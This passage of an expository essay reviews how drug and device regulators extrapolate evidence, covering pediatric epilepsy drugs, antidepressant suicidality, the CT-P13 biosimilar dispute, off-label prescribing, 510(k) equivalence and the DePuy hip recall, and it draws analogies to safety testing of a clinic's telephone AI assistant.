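One of the best-documented successes is the extension of epilepsy drugs from adults to children with partial-onset seizures, which start in one area of the brain. The FDA used to require at least one controlled trial in children for each new drug, and researchers could eventually use those trials to check whether adult results would have predicted the results in children.

In *Efficacy of antiepileptic drugs in adults predicts efficacy in children*, Pellock, Carman and colleagues (2012) reviewed 24 trials in adults and 6 in children aged 2 to 18, covering five drugs. They measured the share of patients whose seizures fell by at least half. The drugs had a statistically significant effect on this share in 37 of 43 adult treatment groups and 5 of 8 child treatment groups. They concluded that adult results predict the response in children over two, but they had data from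 only eight treatment groups of children. UCB Pharma, which sells one of the five drugs, paid for the review, according to Brain & Life's *Making newer antiepileptic drugs available to children*.

In *Extrapolation of Efficacy from Adults to Pediatric Patients*, FDA scientists then analysed trials of eight drugs approved for both groups. They compared blood concentrations at the approved doses, the response to placebo, and the curve relating concentration to seizure reduction. The curves were similar in adults and in children aged four and over. The FDA later extended its conclusion to babies from one month old, because partial-onset seizures are easy to recognise at that age and very similar to those in older patients. The case for the youngest children therefore seems to depend more on the similarity of the disease than on measured responses.

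Companies no longer need a separate trial of benefit in these children, but FDA's *Drugs for Treatment of Partial Onset Seizures* (2024) still requires a study of dosing and short-term tolerability in patients from one month to 16 years old, and a safety study, generally of at least 100 children who take the drug for six months or more. The safety study can be open-label, meaning everyone knows who is taking the drug, and it does not need a placebo group. The policy does not cover other types of seizure, and the finding of similarity left out children whose seizures come from severe disorders such as Lennox-Gastaut syndrome.

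Other trials in children mostly support the policy. *Efficacy of Levetiracetam in Patients With Pediatric Epilepsy* (Balestrini, Puliti and colleagues, 2026) pooled five placebo-controlled trials in 696 patients with drug-resistant seizures of this kind. The share whose seizures fell by at least half was 22 percentage points higher with levetiracetam than with placebo. Three of the trials enrolled only children, and one of those covered 116 children aged one month to four years, though it lasted only about a week. However, levetiracetam was one of the eight drugs the FDA used to justify its policy, so the pooled result is not an independent test of that policy.

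Eslicarbazepine is a better test, because it was not one of the eight and FDA approved it for children by extrapolation in 2017. In *Safety and Efficacy of Eslicarbazepine Acetate in Children*, Das, Ul Haq and colleagues (2025) found three placebo-controlled trials with 742 children. The drug reduced seizure frequency by 0.29 standard deviations more than placebo (confidence interval 0.02 to 0.57), usually considered a small effect. Children taking it were about four times as likely to have double vision. The adult finding that the drug works therefore held in children, but the size of the benefit is still uncertain.

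### Antidepressants

Doctors can prescribe a drug to children even if a regulator has approved it only for adults. When they did this with antidepressants, they were extrapolating from adult trials, but trials in depressed young people often failed to show the same benefit. In 2012, *Relabeling the Medications We Call Antidepressants* described fluoxetine (Prozac) as the only antidepressant with evidence of some benefit in this group. However, *Effects of somatic treatments on suicidal ideation and completed suicides* cites a pooled analysis in which one additional young patient benefited for every eight who took an antidepressant.

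The trials also revealed a harm, an increase in suicidal thoughts or behaviour. The FDA pooled 24 antidepressant trials with about 4,400 depressed young patients and found such thoughts or behaviour in about 4% of those taking the drug and 2% of those taking a placebo. None of the patients died by suicide. Other analyses found increases of different sizes. One found an increase of 0.7 percentage points, or one additional case for every 143 patients. Another, of 22 short studies submitted to European regulators, found 1.67 times the odds of suicidal thoughts or acts in patients treated for depression (confidence interval 1.05 to 2.65).

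A single trial would probably have missed this. The FDA's 24 trials had an average of about 183 patients. If half of them took the drug, rates of 4% and 2% would mean about four cases among those taking it and two among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A safety study like the one the FDA accepts for epilepsy drugs would have done no better. Among 100 depressed patients all taking the drug, doctors would have seen about four cases, but could not have known how many would have occurred without it, since depression itself causes suicidal thoughts. The trials also typically excluded suicidal patients, so they provide the least evidence about those at greatest risk.

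More recent evidence supports the same conclusion but is weaker. *Country-specific psychopharmacological risk of reporting suicidality comparing 38 antidepressants and lithium* used side-effect reports sent to the FDA between 2017 and 2023. Among people taking antidepressants, the odds that a report mentioned suicidality were about seven times as high for patients aged 8 to 17 as for adults aged 25 to 64. But doctors and families choose what to report, and warnings about young patients may have made them more alert to suicidality in that group.

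Some psychiatric drugs behave differently. FDA reviewers found that newer antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia had similar effects in adults and adolescents at similar blood levels, and concluded that companies could consider extrapolating from adults to adolescents. Companies therefore need to show that the two groups respond similarly for each disease and class of drug.

### How often extrapolation has held

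Companies and the FDA have relied on adult evidence for most drugs they studied in children. *Extrapolation of adult data and other data in pediatric drug-development programs* (Dunne et al., 2011) reviewed 370 studies of 166 products that companies submitted between 1998 and 2008. The FDA extrapolated benefit from adult data for 137 of the products (82.5%). Of these, 61% gained approval for a new use in children or for a new age group, compared with 34% of the 29 products without extrapolation. Burckart breaks the results down by the evidence the FDA requested.

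| Evidence requested from children | Products | New or wider use approved |
|---|---|---|
| Two controlled trials of benefit and safety, plus dosing data | 19 | 7 (37%) |
| Cancer drugs: early trials first, continuing only if patients responded | 10 | 3 (30%) |
| One controlled trial large enough to prove benefit, plus dosing data | 67 | 35 (52%) |
| One trial too limited to prove benefit, plus dosing data | 20 | 15 (75%) |
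| Studies relating blood levels to effect, plus safety data | 26 | 19 (73%) |
| Dosing and safety data only | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| Safety data only | 14 | 6 (43%) |

These percentages do not measure how often extrapolation was correct. Approval rates should be higher where the FDA asked for less evidence, because a company that does not have to prove benefit in children cannot be rejected for failing to do so. The FDA also presumably asked for less where it already had good reason to expect similar results. And if it never requested a trial of benefit, there may be no data to show whether the extrapolation was correct.

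The 67 products in the third row come closest to a real test of whether adult results carry over to children. The FDA considered the adult evidence relevant enough to ask for one trial instead of two, but that trial was large enough that it could fail. Only about half of these products gained a new or wider use. The adult result may still have held for the other half, because a trial can also fail if the dose is too low, too few children take part, or a strong placebo response hides a real effect. *Greater Response to Placebo in Children Than in Adults* found a stronger placebo response in children with drug-resistant partial epilepsy than in adults with the same condition. Still, a success rate of about half is a reason not to assume that a benefit in adults will show up in children. The FDA also revised its view of the similarity between adults and children fairly often, changing its approach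 for 13 of the 67 medical uses that Dunne and colleagues examined.

The FDA has nevertheless come to rely more on extrapolation. *Pediatric Efficacy Extrapolation in Drug Development* (2023) reports that the FDA extrapolated benefit completely for 51% of the drugs that gained new labelling information about children between 2015 and 2020, up from 34% between 2009 and 2014. For one common form of childhood arthritis, companies can now rely on adult trials in rheumatoid arthritis and study only how children's bodies handle the drug, as *Facilitating Expedited Drug Approval* describes. Regulators also extrapolate between groups of adults. *Use of Extrapolation in New Drug Approvals* (Feldman, Avorn and Kesselheim, 2022) examined 105 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2015 to 2017. For 21 of them, the approval covered patients unlike those in the main trials, most often because their disease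 was more or less severe. The paper recommends close monitoring after approval.

Asking for more trials also delays guidance on treating new patients. In slides on the University of Maryland's website, Mulugeta estimates that more than eight years pass, on average, between a drug's approval for adults and the addition of information about children to its label. In the meantime, doctors either withhold the drug from children or guess the dose.

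### The same questions for an AI system

For an AI system, the disease corresponds to the danger that the safety measures should prevent. The developer of the clinic's telephone assistant would ask whether callers make the same kinds of dangerous request as people typing in the app, whether they express distress in similar ways, and whether a bad answer would harm them in the same way. Pharmacology corresponds to how a request reaches the model and what the model does with it. The developer would ask whether a spoken request keeps its meaning despite an accent or a bad line, and whether the model processes it much as it would the typed version. The response to treatment corresponds to the effect of the safety measures, so the developer would ask whether refusal training and filters stop as large a share of harmful answers in speech as in text. Side effects would again need separate study,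 for example of whether a confident voice makes a doubtful answer sound certain. To answer any of these questions, the developer would need some measurements from telephone calls as well as the old results from text.

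## Testing only what may differ when a drug goes to new diseases

When a drug goes from adults to children, the disease is meant to stay the same, but a company that wants to sell its drug for a second disease can't rely on that. The drug may work in the first disease through an effect that hardly matters in the second. The right dose may also change. In the trials described below, doctors gave one drug at 3 mg per kilogram of body weight for rheumatoid arthritis and at 5 mg per kilogram for a form of spinal arthritis. The amount of harm worth accepting may change too, so the same safety record can support approval for one disease and count against it for another. Patients with a cancer that will otherwise kill them within months may accept nerve damage from a drug, but patients with mild eczema would not.

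An American company that wants to add a disease to its drug's label must provide "substantial evidence" that the drug works for it, the same legal standard that applied to the first disease. This ordinarily means two well-controlled trials, but the FDA can also accept one trial with confirming evidence, which may come from a closely related disease. For example, a trial of an anti-clotting drug after a heart attack might support a single trial in patients who have just had surgery to open a blocked artery. In the EU, the company applies for an "extension of indication", and EMA weighs benefit against risk in the new disease, as in its *Extension of indication variation assessment report* (2020). In both systems, what the company knows about manufacturing and common side effects mostly carries over, but it usually has to prove the benefit again.

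### Near-copies of biological drugs

Regulators ask for much less evidence when the drug is a biosimilar. A biological drug is a large molecule, usually a protein, that living cells produce. Even the original manufacturer cannot make two identical batches, so a competitor can only make a near-copy, or biosimilar. The original's trials have already shown that the drug benefits patients, so the competitor has to show instead that its copy is similar enough to the original. Companies have typically tested the copy in patients with one or two diseases and asked for approval in all the others the original treats.

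Suppose the original drug works in diseases A and B, and a trial in A finds no difference between the original and the copy. The copy should then also work in B, unless the two differ in a way that matters in B but has no visible effect in A. To rule this out, a company has to consider four factors.

A drug's mechanism of action is the chain of events by which it produces its effect. A drug may have one mechanism in the joints and several in the gut, and a copy can match the original in one mechanism but fall short in another.

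Pharmacokinetics describes how much of a drug reaches the blood, where it goes and how quickly the body clears it. Disease can alter this. For example, protein drugs can leak out through a badly inflamed gut.

Immune reactions matter because the body may make antibodies against a protein drug, and these can neutralise the drug or cause a dangerous reaction during an infusion. The antibodies may be less common in a disease whose patients also take medicines that suppress the immune system, so a trial in that disease could miss a problem.

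Expected toxicity means the side effects the company can predict in each disease, mainly from experience with the original drug. These side effects vary with patients' age, other illnesses and other medicines.

Health Canada's *Summary Basis of Decision for Inflectra* discusses similar issues and adds that disease A should be one in which a trial would show any difference between the products. If the original is only slightly better than a placebo in A, even a poor copy will seem to work about as well.

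### Two regulators and one difference

The best-known dispute over this kind of extrapolation concerns infliximab, an antibody that blocks TNFα, a signalling protein that drives inflammation. The original, Remicade, has been sold in Europe since 1999 for several forms of arthritis, the skin disease psoriasis, and two inflammatory bowel diseases (Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis). Celltrion developed a biosimilar, CT-P13, sold as Remsima and Inflectra.

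Celltrion ran its two main trials in patients with arthritis. One compared CT-P13 with Remicade in 606 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. After 30 weeks, 60.9% of those on CT-P13 had improved by at least 20%, against 58.6% of those on Remicade. The confidence interval for the difference ran from −6 to 10 percentage points, inside the limits of ±15 that Celltrion had set in advance. The other trial measured blood levels of the two drugs in 250 patients with ankylosing spondylitis, an arthritis of the spine. Total exposure to CT-P13 was 104% of total exposure to Remicade (90% confidence interval 94% to 115%). Regulators normally accept an interval between 80% and 125%. Patients' immune reactions to the two products were also similar.

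But laboratory tests showed a difference in the chains of sugars that antibodies carry: fewer of CT-P13's molecules lacked a sugar called fucose. Antibodies without fucose bind more tightly to natural killer cells, which can then destroy the cell attached to the antibody's other end. CT-P13 was therefore worse at triggering this killing, called antibody-dependent cellular cytotoxicity (ADCC), in the most sensitive test.

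ADCC probably matters little in arthritis, where infliximab seems to work by blocking TNFα. In bowel disease the drug probably also works in other ways, and ADCC may be one of them. If so, Celltrion had tested its copy in diseases where the one known difference, in ADCC, could not show up in the results.

In June 2013, EMA nevertheless recommended CT-P13 for every disease that Remicade treats, including bowel disease in children. EMA's *Assessment report Remsima* (2013) says that nobody knew how much each mechanism contributed in bowel disease, but concludes with "a high level of probability" that the difference between the products would not affect patients. The difference disappeared when Celltrion repeated the test in whole blood, where other antibodies compete for the same attachment points. In a test that imitated inflamed tissue, neither product triggered any cell killing, and no published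 study had shown a TNFα blocker triggering it in a patient. The products were equally good at calming cells from the lining of the gut and at producing immune cells that help it heal. EMA also noted that arthritis of the spine and Crohn's disease overlap, since 30% to 60% of patients with spinal arthritis or a related disease have microscopic gut inflammation.

Celltrion had direct evidence from just 23 patients with bowel disease, and could compare them only with past patients on Remicade. It promised to run a randomised trial in Crohn's disease after approval and to follow patients in registries until 2026. It would also use the registries to monitor serious infections, which had been more common with CT-P13 in the rheumatoid arthritis trial. EMA thought the difference was probably due to chance.

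Health Canada approved CT-P13 in January 2014 for arthritis and psoriasis but refused it for bowel disease. Its reviewers knew of EMA's questions and Celltrion's answers. They accepted that the difference in cell killing (ADCC) seemed to disappear when other white blood cells were present, but thought such tests too artificial to rule out a real difference in the body. They also pointed to certolizumab, another TNFα blocker, which cannot trigger ADCC and works about as well as infliximab in psoriasis and psoriatic arthritis but has only a marginal effect in Crohn's disease. Health Canada used the same comparison to justify extending the arthritis results to psoriasis, where nobody had tested CT-P13 either.

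The reviewers had a second worry, about toxicity. Infliximab has a rare association with a cancer called hepatosplenic T-cell lymphoma, which seems to occur only in adolescents and young adults with bowel disease. A trial in arthritis could not reveal whether the copy changed that risk. (A bowel disease trial of ordinary size would be very unlikely to reveal it either.)

The certolizumab comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, because certolizumab lacks the whole region of the antibody that binds to immune cells, and its weak effect in Crohn's disease could come from the loss of some other function. EMA's laboratory evidence was more direct. The regulators disagreed mainly about the burden of proof. EMA accepted that the difference was unlikely to matter, whereas Health Canada wanted proof that it didn't.

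Health Canada changed its mind in June 2016 and approved CT-P13 for adults with bowel disease, still relying on extrapolation. Its *Regulatory Decision Summary for INFLECTRA* cites new laboratory data, further arguments about the mechanisms, and observations of bowel patients. The observations found no unexpected harms but included no comparison with Remicade. Health Canada extended the approval to children in 2019.

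### The NOR-SWITCH trial

The Norwegian government paid for a trial of its own, because hospitals could save a lot of money by moving patients to the cheaper copy. *Switching from originator infliximab to biosimilar CT-P13 compared with maintained treatment* (2017) reports the results. The investigators enrolled 482 adults who had been stable on Remicade for at least six months, and randomly assigned half to switch to CT-P13 at the same dose. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who had switched. Over the next year the investigators counted the patients who got worse on a standard score for their disease, or who agreed with their doctor that their treatment needed a major change.

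The trial's non-inferiority margin was 15 percentage points, meaning CT-P13 would pass if the whole confidence interval for the extra worsening lay below 15. The investigators expected 30% of patients to get worse anyway, so CT-P13 could in principle have passed even if nearly 45% of patients got worse on it.

| Patients who followed the protocol | Worse on Remicade | Worse on CT-P13 | Extra worsening on CT-P13, adjusted, in percentage points (95% interval) |
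|---|---|---|---|
| All six diseases | 53 of 202 (26%) | 61 of 206 (30%) | 4.4 (−3.9 to 12.7) |
| Crohn's disease | 14 of 66 (21%) | 23 of 63 (37%) | 14.3 (−0.7 to 29.3) |
| Ulcerative colitis | 3 of 33 (9%) | 5 of 42 (12%) | 2.6 (−10.0 to 15.2) |

CT-P13 passed when all six diseases were pooled, but the investigators had not enrolled enough patients to test any disease separately. According to *The Great Debate With IBD Biosimilars*, spondyloarthritis, the group that includes arthritis of the spine, was the only one of the six in which CT-P13 met the margin. The entire excess of worsening on CT-P13 came from Crohn's disease, which Health Canada had worried about. Among the other patients, 39 of 136 (29%) got worse on Remicade and 38 of 143 (27%) on CT-P13.

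Chance could still explain the worse result in Crohn's disease. In a trial covering six diseases, one will often look bad by luck, although people already suspected a problem with Crohn's before the trial. Also, 39% of the Crohn's patients on CT-P13 happened to have disease around the anus, which is hard to treat, compared with 26% of those in the other group.

Jørgensen, Goll and colleagues (2020), in *Efficacy and Safety of CT-P13 in Inflammatory Bowel Disease after Switching*, looked more closely at the bowel patients and found no significant differences in blood and stool markers of inflammation, drug levels or antibodies against the drug. These measures are more objective than the main Crohn's score, which depends largely on how patients describe their symptoms. After a year, 65% of the Crohn's patients on CT-P13 were in remission, against 70% on Remicade. The researchers conclude that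 these results refute the suspicion that CT-P13 is inferior, but that goes too far. They describe the Crohn's interval as "just within" the margin, but it extends to 29.3 points, almost twice the margin. The interval also just includes zero, so the trial showed neither that CT-P13 was worse in Crohn's disease nor that it was acceptably similar.

In a 26-week open-label extension of the trial, 380 of the patients took CT-P13. Goll, Jørgensen and colleagues (2019), in *Long-term efficacy and safety of biosimilar infliximab (CT-P13)*, report that 11.6% of those who had just switched from Remicade got worse, against 16.8% of those who had already taken CT-P13 for a year. This is some reassurance about the switch itself, but the extension could not compare the two drugs because nobody in it was still taking Remicade.

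NOR-SWITCH also enrolled only patients who were already doing well, so it did not test whether CT-P13 works for someone starting treatment. Ye and colleagues tested that in patients with active Crohn's disease who had never taken a TNFα blocker. Jørgensen and colleagues write that half the patients on each drug swapped to the other at week 30, and that all four groups had comparable results at week 54. They add that the trial was too small to prove non-inferiority after the swap. The *Joint Canadian Association of Gastroenterology and Crohn’s Colitis Canada Position Statement* was more cautious, noting that CT-P13 might still be up to 15% less effective than the original, which it considered an important difference between two supposedly similar drugs.

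EMA's extrapolation to Crohn's disease was probably sound, given the similar drug levels and inflammation and the results in new patients. A modest loss of benefit is still possible, and a pooled trial with a wide margin was a poor way to look for it.

### Fewer efficacy trials for biosimilars

Regulators are now willing to rely even more on laboratory evidence. EMA's *Reflection paper on a tailored clinical approach in biosimilar development* (2026), adopted on 16 March 2026, expects that most biosimilars will no longer need a comparative efficacy trial, which compares patients' outcomes on the copy and the original. In the United States, the FDA proposed a similar change for therapeutic proteins on 29 October 2025 in *Scientific Considerations in Demonstrating Biosimilarity to a Reference Product* (2025), which was still a non-binding draft in March 2026. Jones Day's *FDA Proposes to Remove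 Comparative Efficacy Studies to Accelerate Biosimilar Development* (2025) explains that laboratory comparisons would replace these trials. Latham & Watkins' *FDA Moves to Streamline Approach to Biosimilars* points out that the FDA had been reducing the need for such trials for years, though the agency calls the proposal a major update.

EMA's scientific argument is that a protein's structure determines what it binds to and therefore what it does. Two proteins with the same structure should then have the same effects. Its practical argument is that, since the 1990s, regulators have accepted laboratory comparisons without a new efficacy trial when makers of biological drugs changed their manufacturing, sometimes even the cells that produce the drug. Efficacy trials in past biosimilar applications also generally added little that mattered to the decision. With CT-P13, for example, laboratory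 tests found the difference, and the trial in rheumatoid arthritis could not help settle whether it mattered in the gut.

In the laboratory comparison, a company should generally test at least ten batches of the original and six of the copy. For each important property, the acceptable range is usually the mean of the original's batches plus or minus x standard deviations, with a smaller x for properties that matter more. If the original's potency averages 100 with a standard deviation of 4, and x is 2, the copy's batches must fall between 92 and 108. The company should write its plan in advance, including what it will do if a critical property falls outside its range.

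The company must still compare blood levels in people, and should use the same study to collect data on side effects and immune reactions. If harmful antibodies tend to appear late, the study may need more than one dose. EMA may still require an efficacy trial if scientists don't understand how the drug works, if laboratory methods cannot characterise it well, or if it acts locally and hardly enters the blood.

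A copy like CT-P13 might have a harder time under this policy, because EMA has become more demanding about one kind of evidence while dropping another. EMA warns that a clear difference in ADCC may rule out approval as a biosimilar if ADCC is part of how the antibody works, and it advises the company to change its manufacturing process instead. A more lifelike test can sometimes outweigh a more sensitive one, as it did in 2013, but only with careful justification.

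The developer of the clinic's telephone assistant could not use this shortcut for refusals, because nobody understands the mechanism behind a refusal well enough to list the properties that have to match.

### Prescribing without bridging evidence

Doctors can usually prescribe a drug for a disease that is not on its label, just as they prescribed adult antidepressants to children. Both are off-label uses. *Influence of data disclosures on physician decisions about off-label uses* cites an estimate that such uses account for about 21% of prescriptions by office-based doctors in the United States. Some have good trials behind them, but the company has never applied for approval. For others, the doctor is extrapolating from the approved disease with little evidence. As *On-Label or Off-Label?* points out, no regulator has weighed benefit against harm for the new use, and the leaflet in the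 box does not cover it. A clinic that adopts a general AI assistant for a purpose its developer never assessed is in much the same position.

Eguale, Buckeridge and colleagues (2016) measured the harm in *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events*, a cohort study that followed patients over time without assigning their treatment. They used the electronic records of 46,021 adults who received 151,305 new prescriptions at primary care clinics in Quebec between 2005 and 2009. Unusually, the records included the reason for each prescription. About 12% of the prescriptions were off-label, and 81% of those lacked strong scientific evidence, according to The Rheumatologist.

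| Use of the drug | Harmful events per 10,000 person-months | Hazard compared with on-label use, adjusted (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| On-label | 12.5 | 1 |
| All off-label | 19.7 | 1.44 (1.30 to 1.60) |
| Off-label without strong evidence | 21.7 | 1.54 (1.37 to 1.72) |
| Off-label with strong evidence | No rate in the abstract | 1.10 (0.88 to 1.38) |

Over a year of treatment, these rates come to about 1.5 harmful events per 100 patients for on-label use and 2.6 for off-label use without strong evidence. Eguale and colleagues conclude that off-label use with strong evidence had the same risk as on-label use. Their result is less certain than that, because the interval ranges from a 12% reduction to a 38% increase. But this interval barely overlaps with the one for off-label use without strong evidence, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the two kinds of off-label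 use.

That doesn't prove that the lack of evidence caused the harm. Doctors chose who received which drug, and they may turn to untested uses when a patient is frail or has not improved on the approved drugs. In The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Off-label prescribing linked with higher rates of adverse drug events*, an outside expert, Dreischulte, was not surprised by the findings because such patients are likely to be more vulnerable to begin with, which may be why companies left them out of trials. The number of drugs a patient takes also affects the risk. McGill University's *BEWARE* reports that patients on eight or more drugs had over five times the risk of those on one or two. Researchers can adjust for the number of drugs, which is in the records, but not for frailty that nobody recorded.

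Comparing the two kinds of off-label use gives a little evidence that sicker patients don't fully explain the extra risk. If doctors gave all off-label drugs to sicker patients, uses with strong evidence should have looked riskier too, but they looked only slightly riskier, if at all. Patients may still differ between the two kinds of use, since good trials are scarcer for rare and complicated illnesses. A randomised trial could separate the drug's effects from differences between patients, but only for one drug and one disease at a time.

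The study also counted only harms, so it cannot show that patients would have been better off without the drugs. It grouped thousands of uses together, and a particular untested use may be quite safe or much worse than the average. A cohort of this size can reveal problems across ordinary practice that small trials before approval would miss. This was possible only because the clinics recorded why each patient was taking each drug. A developer that doesn't know what its customers use an assistant for could not carry out the same kind of study.

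## Starting again when a device's use changes

A company that wants to sell its drug for a new disease usually has to prove the benefit again, but it can reuse much of what it knows about manufacturing and side effects. US law on medical devices is more clear-cut. The maker of a new device may rely on an older one only if both have the same intended use and any new technology raises no different questions of safety. Otherwise, the maker must show that the new device is safe and effective without relying on the older one.

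The argument for this line is that a comparison can only settle questions that someone has already asked about the older device. FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) gives the example of a surgical device that doctors have used only on external injuries. Using a similar device inside a body cavity makes infection a much greater danger, and the file on the older device may contain nothing useful about it. Proof that the two devices work equally well on external injuries would not help assess that danger.

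### How the FDA compares two devices

A maker asks for the comparison in a premarket notification, called a 510(k) after the section of the law that requires it. The maker names a predicate and tries to show that the new device is substantially equivalent to it. About 98% of the devices that the FDA reviews before sale take this route, according to *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (Shapiro, 2014). Most of the others need premarket approval, for which the maker must demonstrate safety and effectiveness without relying on a comparison with another device.

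The FDA first checks that the predicate is eligible. A predicate can be a device that was on sale before 28 May 1976, when the present system began, one that the FDA has since moved out of the highest risk class, or one that was itself cleared as substantially equivalent to another device. Device D can therefore rely on C, C on B and B on A, even though the FDA may never have assessed A independently. A device cannot serve as a predicate if the FDA has taken it off the market or a court has found it adulterated or misbranded, but a voluntary recall by its maker does not disqualify it.

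Intended use comes next. The FDA distinguishes it from the "indications", the particular diseases and patients that a device is for. For example, a metal plate for breaks in the middle of a long bone and one for breaks at its ends have different indications but the same intended use, fixing broken long bones. New indications count as a new intended use only if they raise a safety or effectiveness issue that the predicate did not, or could make an existing issue significantly worse.

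The FDA illustrates this with a device for destroying small areas of heart tissue, which its maker wants to sell as a treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. For this treatment, surgeons must burn a maze of lines across the heart, which carries a greater risk of damaging its electrical system or nearby organs. The treatment must also correct the heartbeat, not only destroy tissue. The FDA therefore considers this a new intended use and requires premarket approval.

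Some changes are more likely to affect safety, such as a move to another part of the body, from adults to children, from hospital to home, or from diagnosing ill people to screening healthy ones. If the FDA decides that the intended use is new, its long-standing policy is to reject the notification without reviewing data on how well the device performs.

If the intended use is the same, the FDA compares the device's technology with its predicate's. A device with the same technological characteristics is substantially equivalent. If the characteristics differ, the FDA asks whether they raise a significant safety or effectiveness question that did not apply to the predicate. For example, a laser for dissecting embryos raises the question of how heat affects the embryo, which did not apply to a mechanical cutter. A new coating on a knee implant raises no different question if the predicate also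 has a coating, because for both implants the FDA has to know whether the coating harms the body and whether it affects how the implant attaches to the bone.

The answer depends a good deal on how broadly the reviewer words the question. "Does the tool damage the embryo?" applies to both the laser and the cutter, but "Does heat damage the embryo?" applies only to the laser. The FDA applies the rule less strictly than it is written. It rarely refuses a device at this step, and new intended uses account for only about 10% of its refusals.

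In the last step, the FDA checks whether the maker's test methods are sound, and then whether the results show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. By law it must ask for no more data than it needs. It first considers whether a description of the device is enough, then considers laboratory tests, animal studies, and finally studies in patients. A description alone is very rarely enough, but the FDA's main device office asks for clinical data in fewer than 10% of cases.

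A maker whose data fall short can try again with better data, but if the device has a new intended use or raises different questions, the maker has to seek premarket approval or, if the risk is low enough, make a De Novo request. Under a De Novo request, the FDA assesses a new type of device on its own merits and places it in a lower risk class. The device can then serve as a predicate for others.

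### The rule applied to the telephone assistant

The FDA describes some devices, such as a scalpel for cutting tissue, as having "tool type" indications. A scalpel for removing a particular kind of cancer falls outside that category. A general AI assistant is like the first scalpel, and the same assistant answering a clinic's telephone line is like the second. Answering the clinic's calls would probably count as a new intended use, since the developer's tests in the app didn't cover whether a seriously ill caller reaches a nurse in time.

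Adding speech might also rule out a claim of equivalence, even if the assistant's use stayed the same. The developer could compare whether the assistant refuses dangerous requests in typed and spoken conversations. But a spoken assistant could mishear "fifteen milligrams" as "fifty", an error a text assistant cannot make. Under the device rule, this one new safety question would be enough to stop the developer from relying on equivalence for the whole product.

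That rule is too blunt for an AI safety case. The possibility that an assistant might mishear a dose is no reason to doubt that it is unable to help with a biological weapon. It makes more sense to apply the rule to each claim separately. The developer would start again on claims that the old tests never addressed, such as accuracy over a bad phone line, and could use a comparison for the rest. A developer has an interest in finding few new questions, so someone else should check its list of them.

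### Adult data for children's devices

Device makers who start again may also still be able to use the old data. ProPharma Group's *FDA Addresses Extrapolating Adult Data for Pediatric Use* explains that a 2007 law allows them to use adult data as evidence that a device works in children. The FDA set out its approach in *Leveraging Existing Clinical Data for Extrapolation to Pediatric Uses of Medical Devices* (2016). Trials of devices in children are difficult, and doctors often use adult devices on children anyway. Whether the adult data can be used depends largely on how similar they are to the group of children in question, according to FDAnews' *FDA Provides Blueprint for Extrapolating Adult Clinical Data for Pediatric Use*.

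After comments from industry, the FDA extended this approach to De Novo requests. A maker that can no longer rely on substantial equivalence can therefore still use its adult trials. It must make a new argument for why those trials bear on children, and supply new evidence where the argument has gaps. This version of the strict position is close to the one drug regulators take with bridging evidence. The main difference is that, under the strict position, nobody presumes the old conclusion still holds.

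### Changes to a device already on sale

Makers also change devices that they already sell, and most changes are too small to justify a new review. In 2011 the FDA drafted an update to its 1997 advice on which changes need one, but the draft drew such strong objections that Congress ordered the agency to withdraw it, according to the National Law Review. The replacement, FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), explains that a maker must notify the agency again if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change in intended use.

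A change can require a new clearance whether its effect is good or bad. A maker that redesigns a device to make it much safer will probably need one, because the redesign might not work as planned. A maker will also usually need one to sell a prescription device over the counter, since patients need different instructions than doctors do. It will seldom need one to make an over-the-counter device prescription-only.

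If a maker's risk assessment shows that a change could have a significant effect, the maker must notify the FDA even if the changed device passes all the original tests. This is sensible, because engineers designed those tests for the old device and its known faults. Similarly, a developer that adds speech to a text assistant and repeats only the typed tests is relying on tests designed for the text-only version.

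Software has its own guidance, FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017). A maker works through these questions:

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect? If so, the maker just records it.
2. Does the change only bring the software back to the specification that the FDA cleared? Again, a record is normally enough.
3. Does the change create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device does not already control, or does it require a new or different control for such a risk? If so, the maker probably needs a new clearance.
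4. Could the change significantly affect how well the device does its clinical job? If so, the maker probably needs a new clearance.

Software faults are systematic, meaning the same conditions produce the same fault every time. Makers often cannot estimate how likely such a fault is to cause harm. When they can't, the FDA tells them to judge the risk by the severity of the harm alone.

In one of the FDA's examples, a surgical robot stops moving if two sensors disagree about the position of its arm. The maker widens the permitted disagreement because the robot keeps stopping unnecessarily, and concludes from its own analysis that the wider limit is still safe. The FDA would still require a new clearance because the maker has loosened a control that prevents serious injury. AI developers do much the same when they relax a filter because users complain that it blocks harmless requests.

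The FDA also warns that a complete rewrite of a core algorithm may need a new clearance even if the maker claims the same performance and risks, because the rewrite may affect performance indirectly. Retraining a language model probably deserves at least as much caution.

Both documents tell makers to compare each change with the version that the FDA last cleared, rather than with the version on sale just before the change. Suppose the FDA cleared a pump whose alarm sounds after 10 seconds, and each of five updates adds one second. At the fifth update, the maker must judge whether the total delay of five seconds is significant, not just the latest second.

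This protection lasts only until the next clearance. If the FDA clears the pump with a 15-second alarm, 15 seconds becomes the new starting point. Other makers can also cite the slower pump as a predicate.

### The ancestry of a metal hip

DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, began selling an artificial hip called the ASR XL in the United States in 2005. Its metal ball moved inside a metal cup. *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (Kim, 2026) reports that DePuy named six predicates, none of which had the new hip's full combination of features. The FDA did not require a clinical trial.

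*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the chain further back, through 95 devices over more than five decades. Some of the oldest were metal-on-metal hips from before 1976, which surgeons had stopped using because too many failed.

In August 2010 DePuy recalled the ASR hips, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 of them worldwide. British registry data had shown that about 13% of patients with an ASR XL needed another operation within five years. In 2016 the FDA ordered makers of metal-on-metal total hip replacements to obtain premarket approval to keep selling them.

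Two faults contributed to this. The chain began with devices that had a poor record, so equivalence to them would have been weak evidence of safety even if every later comparison had been perfect. DePuy also combined features that had not been tested together in any single predicate. The FDA now rejects "split predicates", where a maker takes the intended use from one device and the technology from another with a different use. But a maker may still combine features from several predicates that share an intended use, for example by making a catheter with the tip of one older model and the external part of another.

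### Surgical mesh moved to the pelvis

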